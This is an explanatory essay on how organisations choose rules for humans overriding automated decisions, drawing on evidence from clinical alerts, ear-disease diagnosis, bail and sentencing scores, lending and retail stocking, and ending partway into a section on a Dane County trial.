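# Choosing when humans may override an AI system's decision

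## What counts as an override and which rules can govern it

When an automated system and the person responsible for a decision disagree, some rule has to settle which of them prevails. Hospitals, courts, airlines, benefit agencies and software companies all face this problem because they use systems that recommend or make decisions while a person remains answerable for the result. *Humans in the Loop* (2023), by the law professors Crootof, Kaminski and Price, reports that more than forty government policies in the United States require human oversight of algorithmic decisions or human involvement in them, but that policymakers rarely specify what they want the human to do.

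A doctor orders an antibiotic for a patient already on a blood thinner, and the hospital's prescribing software warns of a dangerous interaction and recommends another drug. The doctor has weighed the interaction and plans to manage it with frequent blood tests. Under free override, the human may always override without giving a reason, so the doctor dismisses the warning and the patient gets the antibiotic. Under no override, the human cannot change the system's decision in the case at hand, so the software rejects the order and the patient gets the substitute. Under justified override, the human must first state a reason or get a second person's approval, so the software holds the order until the doctor types an explanation or a pharmacist signs off. Partial override allows overrides only in one direction, up to a set number, within set limits or by certain people. For example, a hospital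 may let specialists dismiss the warning but not junior doctors.

An override is a human act that replaces, blocks or reverses what an automated system has recommended or begun to do in a particular case. A doctor who disagrees with a system's warning but complies anyway has not overridden it. The override rate is the share of a system's decisions or recommendations that humans override, so it can miss much of their disagreement with the system. Override accuracy is the share of overrides in which the human's choice turns out to be right.

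Staff can also have a formal right to override that means little in practice. Between 2014 and 2019, Poland's public employment service used an algorithm to sort job seekers into three categories with different levels of support. Advisers were allowed to change the category. But *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a paper from the European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), reports that advisers had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidelines on when to step in, and that some local managers discouraged or prohibited overrides because they feared scrutiny from above.

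### Systems that recommend and systems that act

A system that only recommends does nothing until a person acts, while one that acts on its own goes ahead unless a person intervenes. A person who does nothing therefore blocks the first system's decision but allows the second's.

The FAA's *Automation*, a 2003 chapter of the US Federal Aviation Administration's design standard, ranks ten levels of automation, from a system that offers no assistance to one that acts without human intervention. (The agency issued a later edition, Ahlstrom's *Human Factors Design Standard*, in 2016.) At one level, the system executes an action only after the user approves it. At the next, the system gives the user a limited time to veto the action and then executes it. If the operator has stepped away from the desk, the action goes ahead only at the second of these levels. For tasks with greater uncertainty and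 risk, the chapter advises designers to go no further than having the system suggest a preferred option.

Michigan's unemployment agency took the opposite approach with MIDAS, a system for detecting benefit fraud. As Crootof and colleagues recount, MIDAS flagged people, sent them automated questionnaires, often to mailboxes nobody monitored, and charged them with fraud. If no answer came, it began taking money from their wages and tax refunds. No official had to approve any of these steps, so the process continued if officials did nothing.

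Some systems can work either way, and their users may be able to choose. Claude Code, a programming agent made by the AI company Anthropic, asks by default for approval before it runs a command or changes a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people click "approve" without paying close attention. According to Anthropic's usage figures, reposted by the investment professionals' body CFA UK, new users let the agent approve all its own actions in roughly 20 percent of sessions, and the share rises above 40 percent as they gain experience. Experienced users also interrupt more often. They have moved from approving each step to watching and stepping in, which may be a sensible use of attention, but an error they miss now takes effect, and a veto does little good once the agent has deleted the files. Passi and Singh warn in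 *The Oversight Fallacy* (2026) that a small mistake can cascade because such agents work fast and across many systems at once.

The distinction between systems that recommend and systems that act also affects what an observer can learn from the records. A recommendation takes effect only if somebody carries it out, so the observer at least knows that a person acted. If the system acts by itself, the records are the same whether its supervisor checked the decision and agreed or didn't check it at all.

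### One decision, the whole system, and the person affected

An override can be case-level, changing one decision, or system-level, stopping, correcting or withdrawing the whole system. In the European Commission's published text, *Article 14* of the EU's AI Act, which covers human oversight of high-risk systems, lists the two powers separately. The people who oversee such a system must be able to disregard, override or reverse its output "in any particular situation". They must also be able to halt the system in a safe state, using a stop button or something similar.

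The power to override a single decision and the power to withdraw the system call for different knowledge and usually belong to different people. A doctor who dismisses a drug warning needs to know about one patient, while a pharmacy director who switches the warning off needs to know how often it is wrong and takes responsibility for the patients it would have protected. Even if a hundred doctors correctly dismiss the same useless warning, it will still appear for the next patient. A rule against overrides can also leave people some control, because an agency can bind its caseworkers to every decision a system makes and still keep the power to withdraw the system.

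The operator's right to override also differs from the right to human review that some laws give people who want to challenge an automated decision about themselves. The operator can step in before the decision takes effect, without the affected person ever hearing of it. A right of review usually applies only after the person has learned of the decision and objected. In Michigan, the questionnaire was the accused person's opportunity to object, so people who never saw it missed that opportunity.

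### Why give people an override right

The most familiar reason is private information, meaning relevant facts about a case that the human has and the system lacks, whether or not they are secret. Crootof and colleagues give the example of a system that estimates the risk of a medical treatment on the assumption that blood transfusions are available. The assumption holds for most patients, but not for a Jehovah's Witness who refuses transfusions or for patients in a clinic that has no blood to give. A physician who knows that either exception applies should distrust the estimate.

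People may also need to protect values that the designers left out. A system designed only to predict can predict correctly and still recommend the wrong thing. Criminal sentencing guidelines, which work much like an algorithm, omit some mitigating circumstances, and judges sometimes adjust the sentence to account for them. The Jehovah's Witness is another example, because although the patient's refusal of blood is a fact, deciding that it should count for more than a better chance of survival is a judgement about what medicine is for.

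A system can also malfunction, as MIDAS did. A later audit found that 93 percent of its fraud findings were wrong. When a human reviewer took part, 44 percent of the fraud allegations were wrong, which is still a very high error rate. The comparison is rough because the cases that reached a reviewer may have differed from the rest, but it suggests that human review can remove many errors from a badly broken system without making it fit for use. After a class action, the state promised to involve a person in every fraud determination.

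The last reason is accountability. The FAA chapter keeps the user in command partly because automation fails and partly because the user is ultimately responsible for the task. It is hard to hold someone responsible for a result they had no power to change. Crootof and colleagues ask that the person also have information, judgement and time. This reason does not depend on overrides making decisions more accurate. Someone who wants a judge to be accountable for a prison sentence may accept a few more mistakes in return, and measuring accuracy cannot show that they are wrong to do so.

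### Why limit it

People make mistakes even when they have good advice. *Man and machine* (2026), a paper on AI and judicial decisions, cites a 2019 experiment by Ben Green and Yiling Chen in which participants who saw an algorithm's recommendations predicted more accurately than participants who did not. Those who saw the recommendations still did significantly worse than the algorithm, although they could have matched it by following every recommendation.

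Overrides also make decisions less consistent. Every case is special in some way, and if reviewers tailor decisions by default, two people in the same position get different treatment depending on who handled their file. Overrides can introduce bias too. *Discretion in the Loop* (2025), a paper on college advising, cites judges in Kentucky who were more likely to override a low-risk score for Black defendants than for white ones.

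Some situations leave too little time for an override. The FAA chapter requires that users keep a means of override, except when they do not have enough time to make a decision.

### The broken leg

The standard example of when to override a formula comes from Paul Meehl, an American psychologist who mostly argued for following formulas. His 1954 book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, compared the predictions of clinicians with those of simple statistical formulas. Some of his contemporaries rejected the formulas on principle. Gordon Allport called it a fatal non sequitur to reason that if 80 percent of delinquents from broken homes offend again, then this delinquent from a broken home has an 80 percent chance of doing so. Meehl thought that such frequencies were usually the best guide available, but he allowed an exception. Suppose a formula gives a 90 percent probability that a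 certain professor will go to the cinema tonight, and then we learn that the professor has just broken a leg. Any sensible person would override the formula. It has no term for broken legs because they are so rare that none appeared in the data behind it, but a broken leg obviously makes the trip unlikely.

In a 1957 essay, Meehl asked whether we should trust our own judgment when it disagrees with a formula. He answered that we should if the case is as clear as a broken leg, and otherwise "very, very seldom". He worried that people who accept the broken-leg example go on to see such exceptions everywhere.

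Suppose a formula gets 80 percent of ordinary yes-or-no cases right. A person overrides it in ten true broken-leg cases, where a fact the formula lacks makes its answer wrong, and gains ten correct decisions. The person also overrides it in fifty ordinary cases, on hunches that carry no information. About ten of those reversals fix an error and about forty create one, a net loss of thirty. Overall, the person gets twenty fewer decisions right than the formula alone would have, despite having made ten excellent overrides. If both kinds of error are equally bad, a new fact justifies an override only when it lowers the formula's chance of being right in that case from 80 percent to below 50. A broken leg easily lowers it that far, but a nervous manner in an interview probably does not.

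Real private information does seem to exist, though. *Man and machine* describes a study of 62 judges, some of whom outperformed an algorithm's recommendations. The researchers collected further facts from the case reports, such as homelessness, an out-of-state address and aggravating circumstances, and used them to train a model that predicted what each judge would decide. The extra facts improved the predictions for the judges who beat the algorithm and worsened them for the judges who did not. The better judges appear to have picked out the facts that mattered. The sample is small and the evidence only suggestive, but it fits Meehl's warning that people who have more facts than the formula may not know which ones to act on.

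### Automation bias

People can also err by overriding too little. Automation bias is the tendency to accept a system's output instead of checking for oneself. The FAA chapter divides the resulting mistakes into errors of omission, where the automation fails and the person does not notice, and errors of commission, where the person accepts an automated decision without cross-checking it or despite contrary evidence. In a 2023 study that the EDPS paper describes, 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions from an AI system. When the suggestions were wrong, the radiologists' accuracy fell significantly, whatever their level of experience.

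*Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) contrasts automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on algorithms, with algorithm aversion, in which people who have seen an algorithm make a mistake discount its forecasts even though it still outperforms the human alternative. An organisation can have both problems at once if its staff override the system when it is right and accept its decisions when it is wrong. A rule that discourages overriding may reduce algorithm aversion but worsen automation bias.

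A high rate of agreement with an algorithm does not prove automation bias. Spanish police officers followed the recommendations of VioGén, an algorithm that assesses the risk of domestic violence, in 95 percent of cases. The officers may have stopped thinking, or the tool may usually have been right. To tell which, we need to know what happened in the cases where they might have disagreed.

Anyone choosing an override rule therefore has several questions to answer, and the later ones depend on the earlier:

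1. Do the overrides people make improve decisions, and what data would show it?
2. What happens when people may always override, as judges may in bail and sentencing?
3. When is it safer to limit the human's power, as aircraft makers sometimes do, and what must the pilot be able to do when the automation itself is at fault?
4. Does a required reason or second approval stop the bad overrides, or only slow down all of them?
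5. Can limits on number, direction or person keep the overrides that help?
6. Will the person notice that the system is wrong while there is still time to act?
7. What does the law require, and who takes the blame when the decision goes badly?
8. When should people defer to a system more capable than they are, and how should their override rights change as it improves?

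## Measuring whether overrides improve decisions

The arithmetic of the broken-leg example works for any system. Let r be the share of all cases in which people override the system. Let h be the share of those overrides in which the human is right (the override accuracy), and m the share of the same cases in which the system would have been right. Overriding then changes accuracy by

r(h − m)

Whether overrides improve decisions depends only on the cases people override, because the system's answer stands in the rest whether or not overrides are allowed. The system's overall accuracy therefore doesn't affect the result. A system that is right 95 percent of the time may be right in only 30 percent of the cases people override, which would mean they are good at choosing which cases to override.

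When there are only two options, either the human or the system must be right in each override, so m = 1 − h and the change becomes r(2h − 1). Overrides then help only if h is above one half. In the broken-leg example, the person was right in 20 of 60 overrides, so h is one third, m is two thirds, and the change is 60 × (1/3 − 2/3) = −20 correct decisions. With three or more options, the human and the system can both be wrong, and the one-half threshold no longer applies. A doctor who replaces the software's choice of antibiotic and is right 40 percent of the time still improves decisions if the software would have been right in only 25 percent of those cases.

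The override rate alone does not measure whether overrides improve decisions. Suppose doctors at each of two hospitals override 100 of 1,000 yes-or-no recommendations from an AI system. If the doctors are right in 80 of those cases at the first hospital and 20 at the second, the first hospital makes 60 more correct decisions than it would have by accepting every recommendation, and the second makes 60 fewer.

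### When one error costs more than the other

Measuring accuracy gives every mistake equal weight, but mistakes rarely do equal harm. Suppose software recommends whether to test a patient for an infection, and a missed infection does nine times as much harm as an unnecessary test. A doctor who adds a test against the software's advice prevents nine units of harm when right and causes one when wrong, so the override is worth making if the doctor is right more than one time in ten. A doctor who cancels a recommended test prevents one unit of harm when right and causes nine when wrong, so that override is worth making only if the doctor is right more than nine times in ten.

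In general, if a correct override removes an error that costs a, and a mistaken override adds an error that costs b, then overrides between two options help when

h > b / (a + b)

With equal costs this is one half again.

Now suppose the doctors add 100 tests and are right in 30 cases. They prevent 270 units of harm and cause 70, a net benefit of 200, although most of these overrides were mistaken. They also cancel 100 tests and are right in 80 cases. These mostly correct overrides prevent 80 units of harm but cause 180, a net loss of 100. An auditor who pooled the two groups would find that 110 of 200 overrides were right, conclude that overriding was mildly useful, and miss that the cancellations did more harm than good. Auditors therefore need to measure override accuracy separately for each direction.

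Someone must also decide how much weight to give each kind of error, and the people harmed by those errors may disagree. D'Amour (2025), in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, points out that a wrongly approved loan mostly hurts the lender, while a wrongly refused one mostly hurts the applicant. A lender that counts only its own losses will allow overrides that refuse credit more readily than overrides that grant it.

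### A worked case: diagnosing ear disease

*Deep Learning–Assisted Diagnosis of Middle Ear Diseases in Otoendoscopy* (Yi, Chae and colleagues, October 2026) gives enough detail to work through the calculation. In the study, 13 clinicians diagnosed 100 still images of the ear, first unaided and then, three months later, with an AI system's diagnosis in view. The main diagnosis had three options: chronic otitis media, fluid in the middle ear, or neither.

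In 499 of the 1,300 assessments, the clinician's unaided diagnosis differed from the AI's. On the second reading, clinicians switched to the AI's diagnosis in 395 of these cases and rejected it in the other 104. They were right in 33 of those 104, so h is about 32 percent. Because there were three options, we still need m.

The AI was wrong on 5 of the 100 images, and 13 clinicians saw each image, so it was wrong in 65 assessments. In 16 of those, clinicians switched to the AI's wrong answer. The AI was therefore wrong in at most 49 of the 104 rejections and right in at least 55. The rejections caused a net loss of at least 22 correct diagnoses (55 − 33).

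The study's other counts narrow the estimate. In the remaining 801 assessments, the clinician had agreed with the AI from the start, and 42 of these ended with a wrong diagnosis. The clinician's initial diagnosis was right in 33 of the 42 and wrong in the other nine. The AI was therefore also wrong in those nine, which leaves at most 40 of its errors among the 104 rejections. So the AI was right in at least 64 of the rejections, and similar reasoning puts the maximum at 69. The net loss was between 31 and 36 correct diagnoses, or about 2.5 percentage points of accuracy.

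In the 33 diagnoses that went from right to wrong, the clinicians had earlier given the correct answer but chose a different one after the AI showed them the same correct answer. Yi and colleagues attribute this to the ordinary variation between one doctor's readings of the same image on different days. These changes are still overrides, and they led to the loss of about as many correct diagnoses as the 104 rejections did. An auditor who looked only at cases where the clinician initially disagreed with the AI would miss them.

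The damage was also uneven across levels of experience:

| Clinicians | Accuracy unaided | Accuracy with AI | AI diagnoses rejected after initial disagreement | Clinician right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 otology professors | 78.7% | 89.7% | 26 | 11 |
| 5 senior residents | 65.0% | 93.8% | 30 | 14 |
| 5 junior residents | 54.4% | 86.6% | 48 | 8 |

The same method gives at least 32 correct AI diagnoses among the 48 that junior residents rejected, so their rejections alone lost at least 24 correct diagnoses. The counts are not enough to tell whether the senior residents' rejections helped or hurt.

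The clinicians had little chance to override well, though. They saw only the image that the AI had analysed, with no patient history or live examination, so they had no information that the AI lacked. They typically spent three seconds on an image. The researchers had kept only images on which two specialists independently agreed, which probably removed many of the hard cases where a clinician might have helped. They also left out fully normal ears, and the AI had learned from the same hospital's images. The study is good evidence that people lose accuracy when they second-guess a strong system using the same facts, but weak evidence about doctors who can question and examine the patient.

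### Better than the system, or better than the person

Out of 1,300 assessments, the clinicians got 833 right unaided and 1,171 right with the AI. The AI alone would have got 1,235 right. Using the AI was a large success compared with working unaided, although some of the gain may come from practice or memory because all the clinicians did the unaided reading first. It was a failure compared with the AI alone, which would have got 64 more assessments right.

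Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) name the two standards in *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*. "Human augmentation" means that people with the system do better than people alone. "Human–AI synergy" means that the combination does better than either people or the system alone. Vaccaro and colleagues note that augmentation can be the sensible goal when legal, ethical or safety reasons rule out full automation.

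Someone choosing an override rule can use the two comparisons to decide different things. Checking whether people who can override the system are more accurate than the system alone shows whether free override is better than no override. Checking whether they are at least as accurate as unaided humans shows whether the organisation should use the system at all. Suppose doctors are right 85 percent of the time unaided, a system is right 70 percent of the time, and doctors using the system are right 80 percent of the time. The doctors' overrides add ten percentage points to the system's accuracy, so the override right is clearly worth having. But the doctors would be more accurate still without the system.

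The sum r(h − m) covers only the comparison with the system. An override log doesn't record what the same people would have decided without seeing a recommendation, and asking them afterwards doesn't help much, because the recommendation may already have swayed them. To compare against unaided decisions, an organisation needs people to make some decisions without the system, like the unaided readings in the ear study.

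### When nobody sees what would have happened

The ear study had known correct answers. Most organisations don't, and the outcomes they see depend on what they decided. As a graduate student, D'Amour advised a company that made very small loans and wanted to know whether an algorithm could improve on its loan officers. The company could look up whether borrowers repaid loans that an officer had approved and the algorithm would have refused. It had no repayment data for loans that an officer had refused and the algorithm would have approved, because those loans were never made.

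We see outcomes only for the option chosen, so we cannot score the rejected option directly. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) named this problem and illustrated it with bail, where a court learns whether a defendant would miss the hearing only if the judge releases the defendant.

Selective labels distort audits of overrides because lenders observe repayment only on the loans they grant. If an officer overrides a recommended refusal and the borrower defaults, the default appears in the records. If the officer instead refuses an applicant the system recommended approving, the records can't show whether that applicant would have repaid. A manager who judges officers by recorded defaults will therefore see the mistakes of lenient officers but miss those of strict ones.

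Missing outcomes can also outweigh everything else in the comparison. Suppose officers refuse 100 out of 1,000 applicants whom the algorithm would have approved. Those overrides added 100 correct decisions if all 100 applicants would have defaulted, and removed 100 if all would have repaid. The two possibilities differ by 20 percentage points of accuracy, and further analysis of the same loan records can't narrow that gap without extra assumptions.

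An officer may have refused applicants because of something that wasn't in their files, so we can't assume they would have behaved like approved applicants with similar files. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) treats the possibility that the decision-maker saw information the algorithm lacked as a further complication of the problem. This is awkward for defenders of override rights, because such private information is the main reason for having those rights and also makes overrides hard to score.

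Some fields don't have this problem. A company sees later sales whether or not a planner changed the demand forecast, so it can check the accuracy of both the original and the adjusted forecast. Goodwin and De Baets, in *Forecast value added in demand planning*, made this comparison for about 147,000 forecasts pooled from six studies. Planners' adjustments typically improved accuracy for only just over half of the products. Upward adjustments were more likely to make forecasts worse, while downward ones usually helped, especially when large. Here too, a single figure for all overrides would have hidden this difference.

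Where outcomes depend on the decision, an experiment can partly show whether overrides improve decisions. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) proposes randomising, case by case, whether the human sees the system's recommendation. The human still makes every decision, so the design is possible even where the law forbids automation.

Suppose a lender randomly assigns loan applications to be decided with or without recommendations. In 1,000 cases without them, officers approve 600 loans, of which 540 are repaid and 60 default. In another 1,000 cases with them, officers approve 620, of which 570 are repaid and 50 default. Nobody knows how many of the refused applicants would have repaid, but because assignment was random, the total number of applicants who would repay, G, should be about the same in both groups. The errors are the defaults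 plus the good applicants refused: 60 + (G − 540) without recommendations and 50 + (G − 570) with them. Subtracting the second from the first cancels G and shows that the recommendations prevented about 40 errors per thousand cases, although the error rate in each group remains unknown.

The method assumes that the applicant doesn't know whether the officer saw a recommendation, since that knowledge might change the applicant's behaviour. It can estimate whether the recommendations help the human, but it gives only a range for how well the system would do alone, because nobody has tried that. When Ben-Michael and colleagues applied the method to bail decisions in Wisconsin, the range was narrow enough to show that the recommendations alone would have done worse than the judge on some outcomes.

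### Randomising the right to override

The cleanest way to learn whether an override right helps is to grant it at random. *Field Experiment on the Profit Implications of Merchants' Discretionary Power* (Kesavan and Kushwaha, 2020) reports such an experiment at an American car parts retailer, where merchants decide which parts each store stocks. The company had built a tool that forecast local demand from data such as car registrations and the weather, and flagged slow-selling products for removal. The merchants rejected more than half of the tool's choices and kept those products on the shelves.

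To find out whether the merchants were right, the company followed their overrides in some stores and ignored them in a random selection of others, for 12 months and across more than 30,000 products, according to George Mason University's *In an Algorithmic Workplace, How Can Humans Excel?* (2021). This avoids the problem of selective labels, because a product that the merchants wanted to keep stayed on the shelf in some stores and was removed from others, and the company could see what happened in both. The company also measured profit, which reflects the different costs of wrongly keeping and wrongly removing a product.

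The merchants' overrides lowered profit by 5.77 percent overall, but the effect depended on how long a product had been on the market. Overrides reduced profit on mature and declining products and raised it by more than 23 percent on new products whose sales were still growing. The losses outweighed the gains because most car parts are mature or declining. The overall figure alone would have justified taking away the merchants' right to override, even for the new products where overrides raised profit.

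The researchers attribute this pattern to the merchants' private information. A new part has no sales history, so the tool has little data to use. Manufacturers learn early which parts fail because they supply the dealers who provide parts for cars under warranty, and the merchants talk to the manufacturers all the time. This explanation rests on interviews, not the experiment, but it fits the pattern well, since overrides helped where the merchants had facts that the system lacked and hurt where the system had years of data.

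If those effects hold, this retailer would probably have earned more by honouring overrides for new products only than by allowing all overrides or none. An organisation that runs a similar test should therefore decide in advance which kinds of case to examine separately, choosing those where its staff are likely to know more than the system.

Online shops can copy the experiment. Huelden, Jascisens and colleagues used two field experiments to study managers who override a pricing algorithm at Zalando, a European fashion retailer. But a hospital cannot ignore a random half of its doctors' objections when a doctor believes that a patient will come to harm. It could instead randomise whether doctors see the recommendation, as in the bail study, or randomise the override right only for decisions that are easy to reverse. Even then, staff who learn that half of their overrides have no effect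 may take less care over them, which would make the experiment understate how much a real override right can improve decisions.

### What the experiments find on average

The review by Vaccaro and colleagues covers 106 laboratory experiments, published between January 2020 and June 2023, that compared people, AI systems and the two together. In more than 95 percent of the human-AI combinations, a person received input from the system and made the final decision, so the review largely tests free override.

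On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but worse than whichever did better alone, the people or the AI. The reviewers measured these differences with Hedges' g, which divides the gap between two groups' average performance by the typical spread of individual results, so that experiments with different scales can be pooled. The gain over people alone was medium to large (0.64), and the shortfall against the better of the people or the AI alone was small (0.23).

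The average combines two opposite results. When the AI was better than the human at the task, the two together did worse than the AI alone (g = −0.54). When the human was better, the combination did better than either alone (g = 0.46). One of the reviewed papers used the same design for different tasks, with an AI that was right 73 percent of the time in each. People alone were right 55 percent of the time at spotting fake hotel reviews and 69 percent with the AI's help, which was still below the AI alone. At identifying birds, people were right 81 percent of the time alone and 90 percent with the AI. The reviewers suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at telling when the AI is wrong, which is plausible, though the experiments didn't test it directly.

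These studies predate most current systems. In October 2026 the same team published an update, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, using AI agents to find the papers and extract the results. It covers only generative AI, and almost none of its 420 papers were in the earlier review. As before, people working with AI did better than people alone, here by 0.53, but worse than the people or the AI alone, whichever was better, here by 0.35. The shortfall comes from only 54 experiments, because most researchers never measured the AI by itself, and it shrinks to 0.20 without the outliers. Results vary so widely in both reviews that neither average can predict what will happen in a particular hospital or office.

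Such experiments may also underrate people. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* (Berger, Burton and colleagues, 2025) re-examined the 74 papers behind the 2024 review. The typical study was a single session of about 30 cases with no practice, and only 10 of the 74 told participants whether their answers had been right. In the studies with feedback, the human and AI together did slightly better than the better of the two alone (g = 0.12), while in the others they did worse (g = −0.17). Neither figure is clearly different from zero, and no study randomised feedback, so the evidence is tentative. Still, people probably can't learn when to distrust a system if they never find out when it was wrong.

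Experienced staff don't necessarily have that advantage over laboratory participants. A loan officer who refuses an applicant never learns whether the applicant would have repaid, and so can repeat the same bad override for an entire career. Because of selective labels, neither the person who overrides nor the auditor sees the outcome. An organisation that wants its staff to override well may therefore have to approve a few of the refused cases at random, at some cost, and tell the staff what happened.

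## Letting people always override: bail and sentencing

After an arrest in the United States, a judge decides whether the accused waits for trial at home or in jail, and on what terms. In many courts, the judge now receives a risk score and is free to ignore it. States have made such scores advisory at sentencing too, according to *Judging Risk*, an article in the *California Law Review*. American criminal courts have let judges override risk scores freely for years, and researchers have studied the results closely.

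A risk score estimates the chance of a missed court date, a new arrest or a new conviction. It does not measure guilt or how much punishment a crime deserves, and it is an imperfect measure of future crime because the police never hear of many offences. Most of the tools simply add up points for things like age and past convictions, and they predict moderately well. Suppose we pick at random one released defendant who had the predicted outcome and one who did not. In the studies of pretrial tools that *Man and machine* collects, the first defendant has the higher score 64 to 73 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent for guessing. A judge with more information therefore has plenty of room to improve on the score.

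Judges usually see a recommendation as well as a score. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) studies a large mid-Atlantic city where the judge gets a report with two scores from 1 to 6, one for missing court and one for a new arrest, along with the facts behind them. A new-arrest score of 6 leads to a recommendation to detain, and a lower score leads to a recommendation to release, sometimes with regular check-ins. No one can determine the right cutoff from the data alone, because it depends on how many people a city is willing to jail to prevent one crime.

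The best-known legal ruling on these scores is *State v. Loomis*, which the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided in 2016. Eric Loomis had received a six-year prison sentence after a judge saw his high-risk scores from COMPAS, a commercial tool whose maker keeps its method secret. He argued that this denied him due process. The court upheld the sentence. It ruled that judges may consider such a score but may not let it determine whether someone goes to prison or for how long, and that they must explain which other factors independently support the sentence. The ruling binds only Wisconsin's courts, where it turns the right to override into something close to a duty, because a judge who based a sentence on the score alone would be breaking the law.

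### Virginia's sentencing scores

In the early 2000s Virginia began scoring people convicted of nonviolent felonies, so that judges could divert those at low risk from prison or jail to alternatives such as probation. *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans* (Stevenson and Doleac, 2019) examined what the judges did with the scores.

They compared people just below the cutoff, whom the tool recommended for diversion, with people just above it, who were much alike but got no such recommendation. Comparing all high and low scorers would have been misleading, because high scorers tend to have longer records and would get longer sentences anyway. Those just below the cutoff were 6 percentage points less likely to be behind bars, and their sentences were about 23 percent shorter. So the recommendation influenced judges, but they still diverted fewer than half of the people whom the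 tool recommended for diversion.

To find the overall effect, Stevenson and Doleac compared sentences before and after the change, using offenders the tool did not cover as a control group. Total incarceration of nonviolent offenders stayed the same. Judges shifted prison and jail time from low scorers to high scorers, which should have reduced reoffending if the scores helped them identify the people most likely to reoffend. Stevenson and Doleac found no robust evidence of a reduction. Judges also seemed to use the scores less over time.

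This was disappointing because one simulation had suggested that using an algorithm to decide who stays in jail before trial could cut crime by up to 24 percent without jailing more people. But the simulation assumed that the algorithm would make the decision, whereas judges in Virginia only used it as advice.

Stevenson and Doleac checked some other explanations. The people whom judges incarcerated reoffended less for up to seven years after sentencing, which is evidence against the idea that prison cancelled its own benefit by making high-risk people more likely to offend later. The score might also have been poor, since future crime is hard to predict and even the researchers' own model explained less than 3 percent of the variation in reoffending. But both scores could still sort many defendants by risk. The judges' choices about whom to spare explained at least part of the result.

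### Overrides that express values

Young people reoffend more than older people, so almost every risk tool gives them higher scores. But courts have long punished young people less, because they seem less to blame for what they do. In Virginia, a 20-year-old defendant's age therefore pushed the risk score towards prison, but also gave the judge a reason not to impose it.

The judges mostly followed the principle. Adopting the scores raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 4 percentage points relative to older defendants. In Stevenson and Doleac's simulation, full compliance with the recommendations would have raised it by 15 points. Young defendants' sentences grew by 12 percent relative to older defendants' sentences, and would have grown by 53 percent under full compliance. These figures come from the 2019 working paper. In the published version, Stevenson and Doleac (2024)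 again find no detectable gain in public safety and no fall in incarceration. They add that strict adherence would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young.

A judge who spares a 20-year-old may be acting on a value rather than correcting the score. One way to distinguish the two is to ask whether the judge would still override the tool if they knew its prediction was correct. A judge who thinks the tool didn't account for a defendant's new job and stable home would not, but a judge who thinks 20-year-olds deserve a second chance would.

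The distinction matters for audits because the measure r(h − m) counts an override as right when the person it spares does not reoffend. That is a fair test if the judge was trying to predict reoffending. But if the judge accepted a higher risk for the sake of a young defendant, a new arrest is a consequence of the override and does not show that it was a mistake. Economists call this the omitted-payoff problem. An auditor who scores Virginia's judges on reoffending alone will therefore overstate how badly they predict.

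But not every bad override should be excused as an expression of values. Judges can defend leniency for the young as a principle in open court, but not leniency for white defendants. And when a principle covers a whole class of people, the state can build it into the recommendation, for instance by setting a more lenient cutoff for defendants under 23. Young defendants would then get the same leniency whichever judge they had, and the remaining overrides would be better evidence of what judges know about individual cases.

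### Comparing judges at equal release rates

Bail is a cleaner test of prediction than sentencing. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, the law lets judges consider only the risk that a defendant will miss court or commit a new crime before trial, not mercy or what the defendant deserves. Judges there may override the system's recommendations for any reason. They rejected 12 percent of the recommendations to release and 54 percent of the recommendations to detain, or 18 percent overall.

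A strict judge and a lenient judge will have different misconduct rates even if they are equally good at predicting, because the strict judge releases only the safest people. Angelova and colleagues removed this difference by comparing each judge with the algorithm at that judge's own release rate. If a judge released 80 percent of defendants, they asked how much misconduct would have followed had the court released the 80 percent with the lowest risk scores. A judge who overrides only to be more lenient or strict overall, and otherwise ranks people as the algorithm does, will have the same misconduct rate as the algorithm, so any gap reflects a disagreement about who is dangerous.

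Angelova and colleagues got around the problem of selective labels because courts assigned judges more or less at random to defendants arrested at the same time and place, so the judges saw similar mixes of people. Suppose that among low-scoring defendants, judges who release 80 percent see misconduct from 12 percent of those they release, and judges who release 90 percent see it from 14 percent. Extending that trend to a judge who releases everyone gives 16 percent, an estimate of the misconduct rate if the whole low-scoring group were released. The researchers repeated this for many cutoffs.

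At equal release rates, the judges' overrides raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 24 more defendants per thousand released. When they overrode the algorithm, 90 percent of the judges did worse than it and 10 percent did better. Nearly 70 percent of all the judges would have done better by flipping a coin. In the abstract of the version later published in the *Review of Economic Studies*, Angelova and colleagues repeat the 90 and 10 percent figures and write that "most" judges were no better than random.

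The result depends heavily on extending those lines. Without the random assignment of judges, the same records would be consistent with anywhere from none to 98 percent of the judges doing worse than the algorithm. But most of the judges released a large share of defendants, so the lines usually needed only a short extension, and the result held when the researchers changed the method of extending them. It also held when they counted only missed court dates, only new crimes or only violent ones, which makes it unlikely that the judges were worried about a different kind of misconduct.

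The better judges' advantage seems to lie in which private information they acted on. They did not override more often or for defendants who looked different on paper, and they had similar politics and years of experience to the rest, though far fewer of them had worked in law enforcement. The weaker judges gave too much weight to an out-of-state address, which predicts little, and too little to aggravating factors noted by the pretrial officer, which predict a lot. They also detained more low-risk people after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for a serious violent offence while on release, with no detectable improvement in their results. In a survey, the better judges reported paying far more attention to mental health, substance abuse and money when setting bail, while the weaker judges reported putting far more weight on demographic factors such as race.

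These judges normally decided from the report alone, before speaking to the defendant or a lawyer, and the hearing then took less than five minutes. The study therefore offers little evidence about what a judge might learn from a proper hearing. The estimates are also too noisy to identify which judges are in the best tenth, which makes it hard for a court to let only those judges override.

### The Dane County trial

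Before-and-after studies are a weak guide to whether risk scores help judges. *Man and machine* describes a pooled analysis of 22 observational studies, which found slightly less incarceration and reoffending where courts used risk tools, but more than half of the studies had a serious risk of bias. The randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin, in which a judge saw the recommendations in some cases but not in others, is much stronger evidence on this question.

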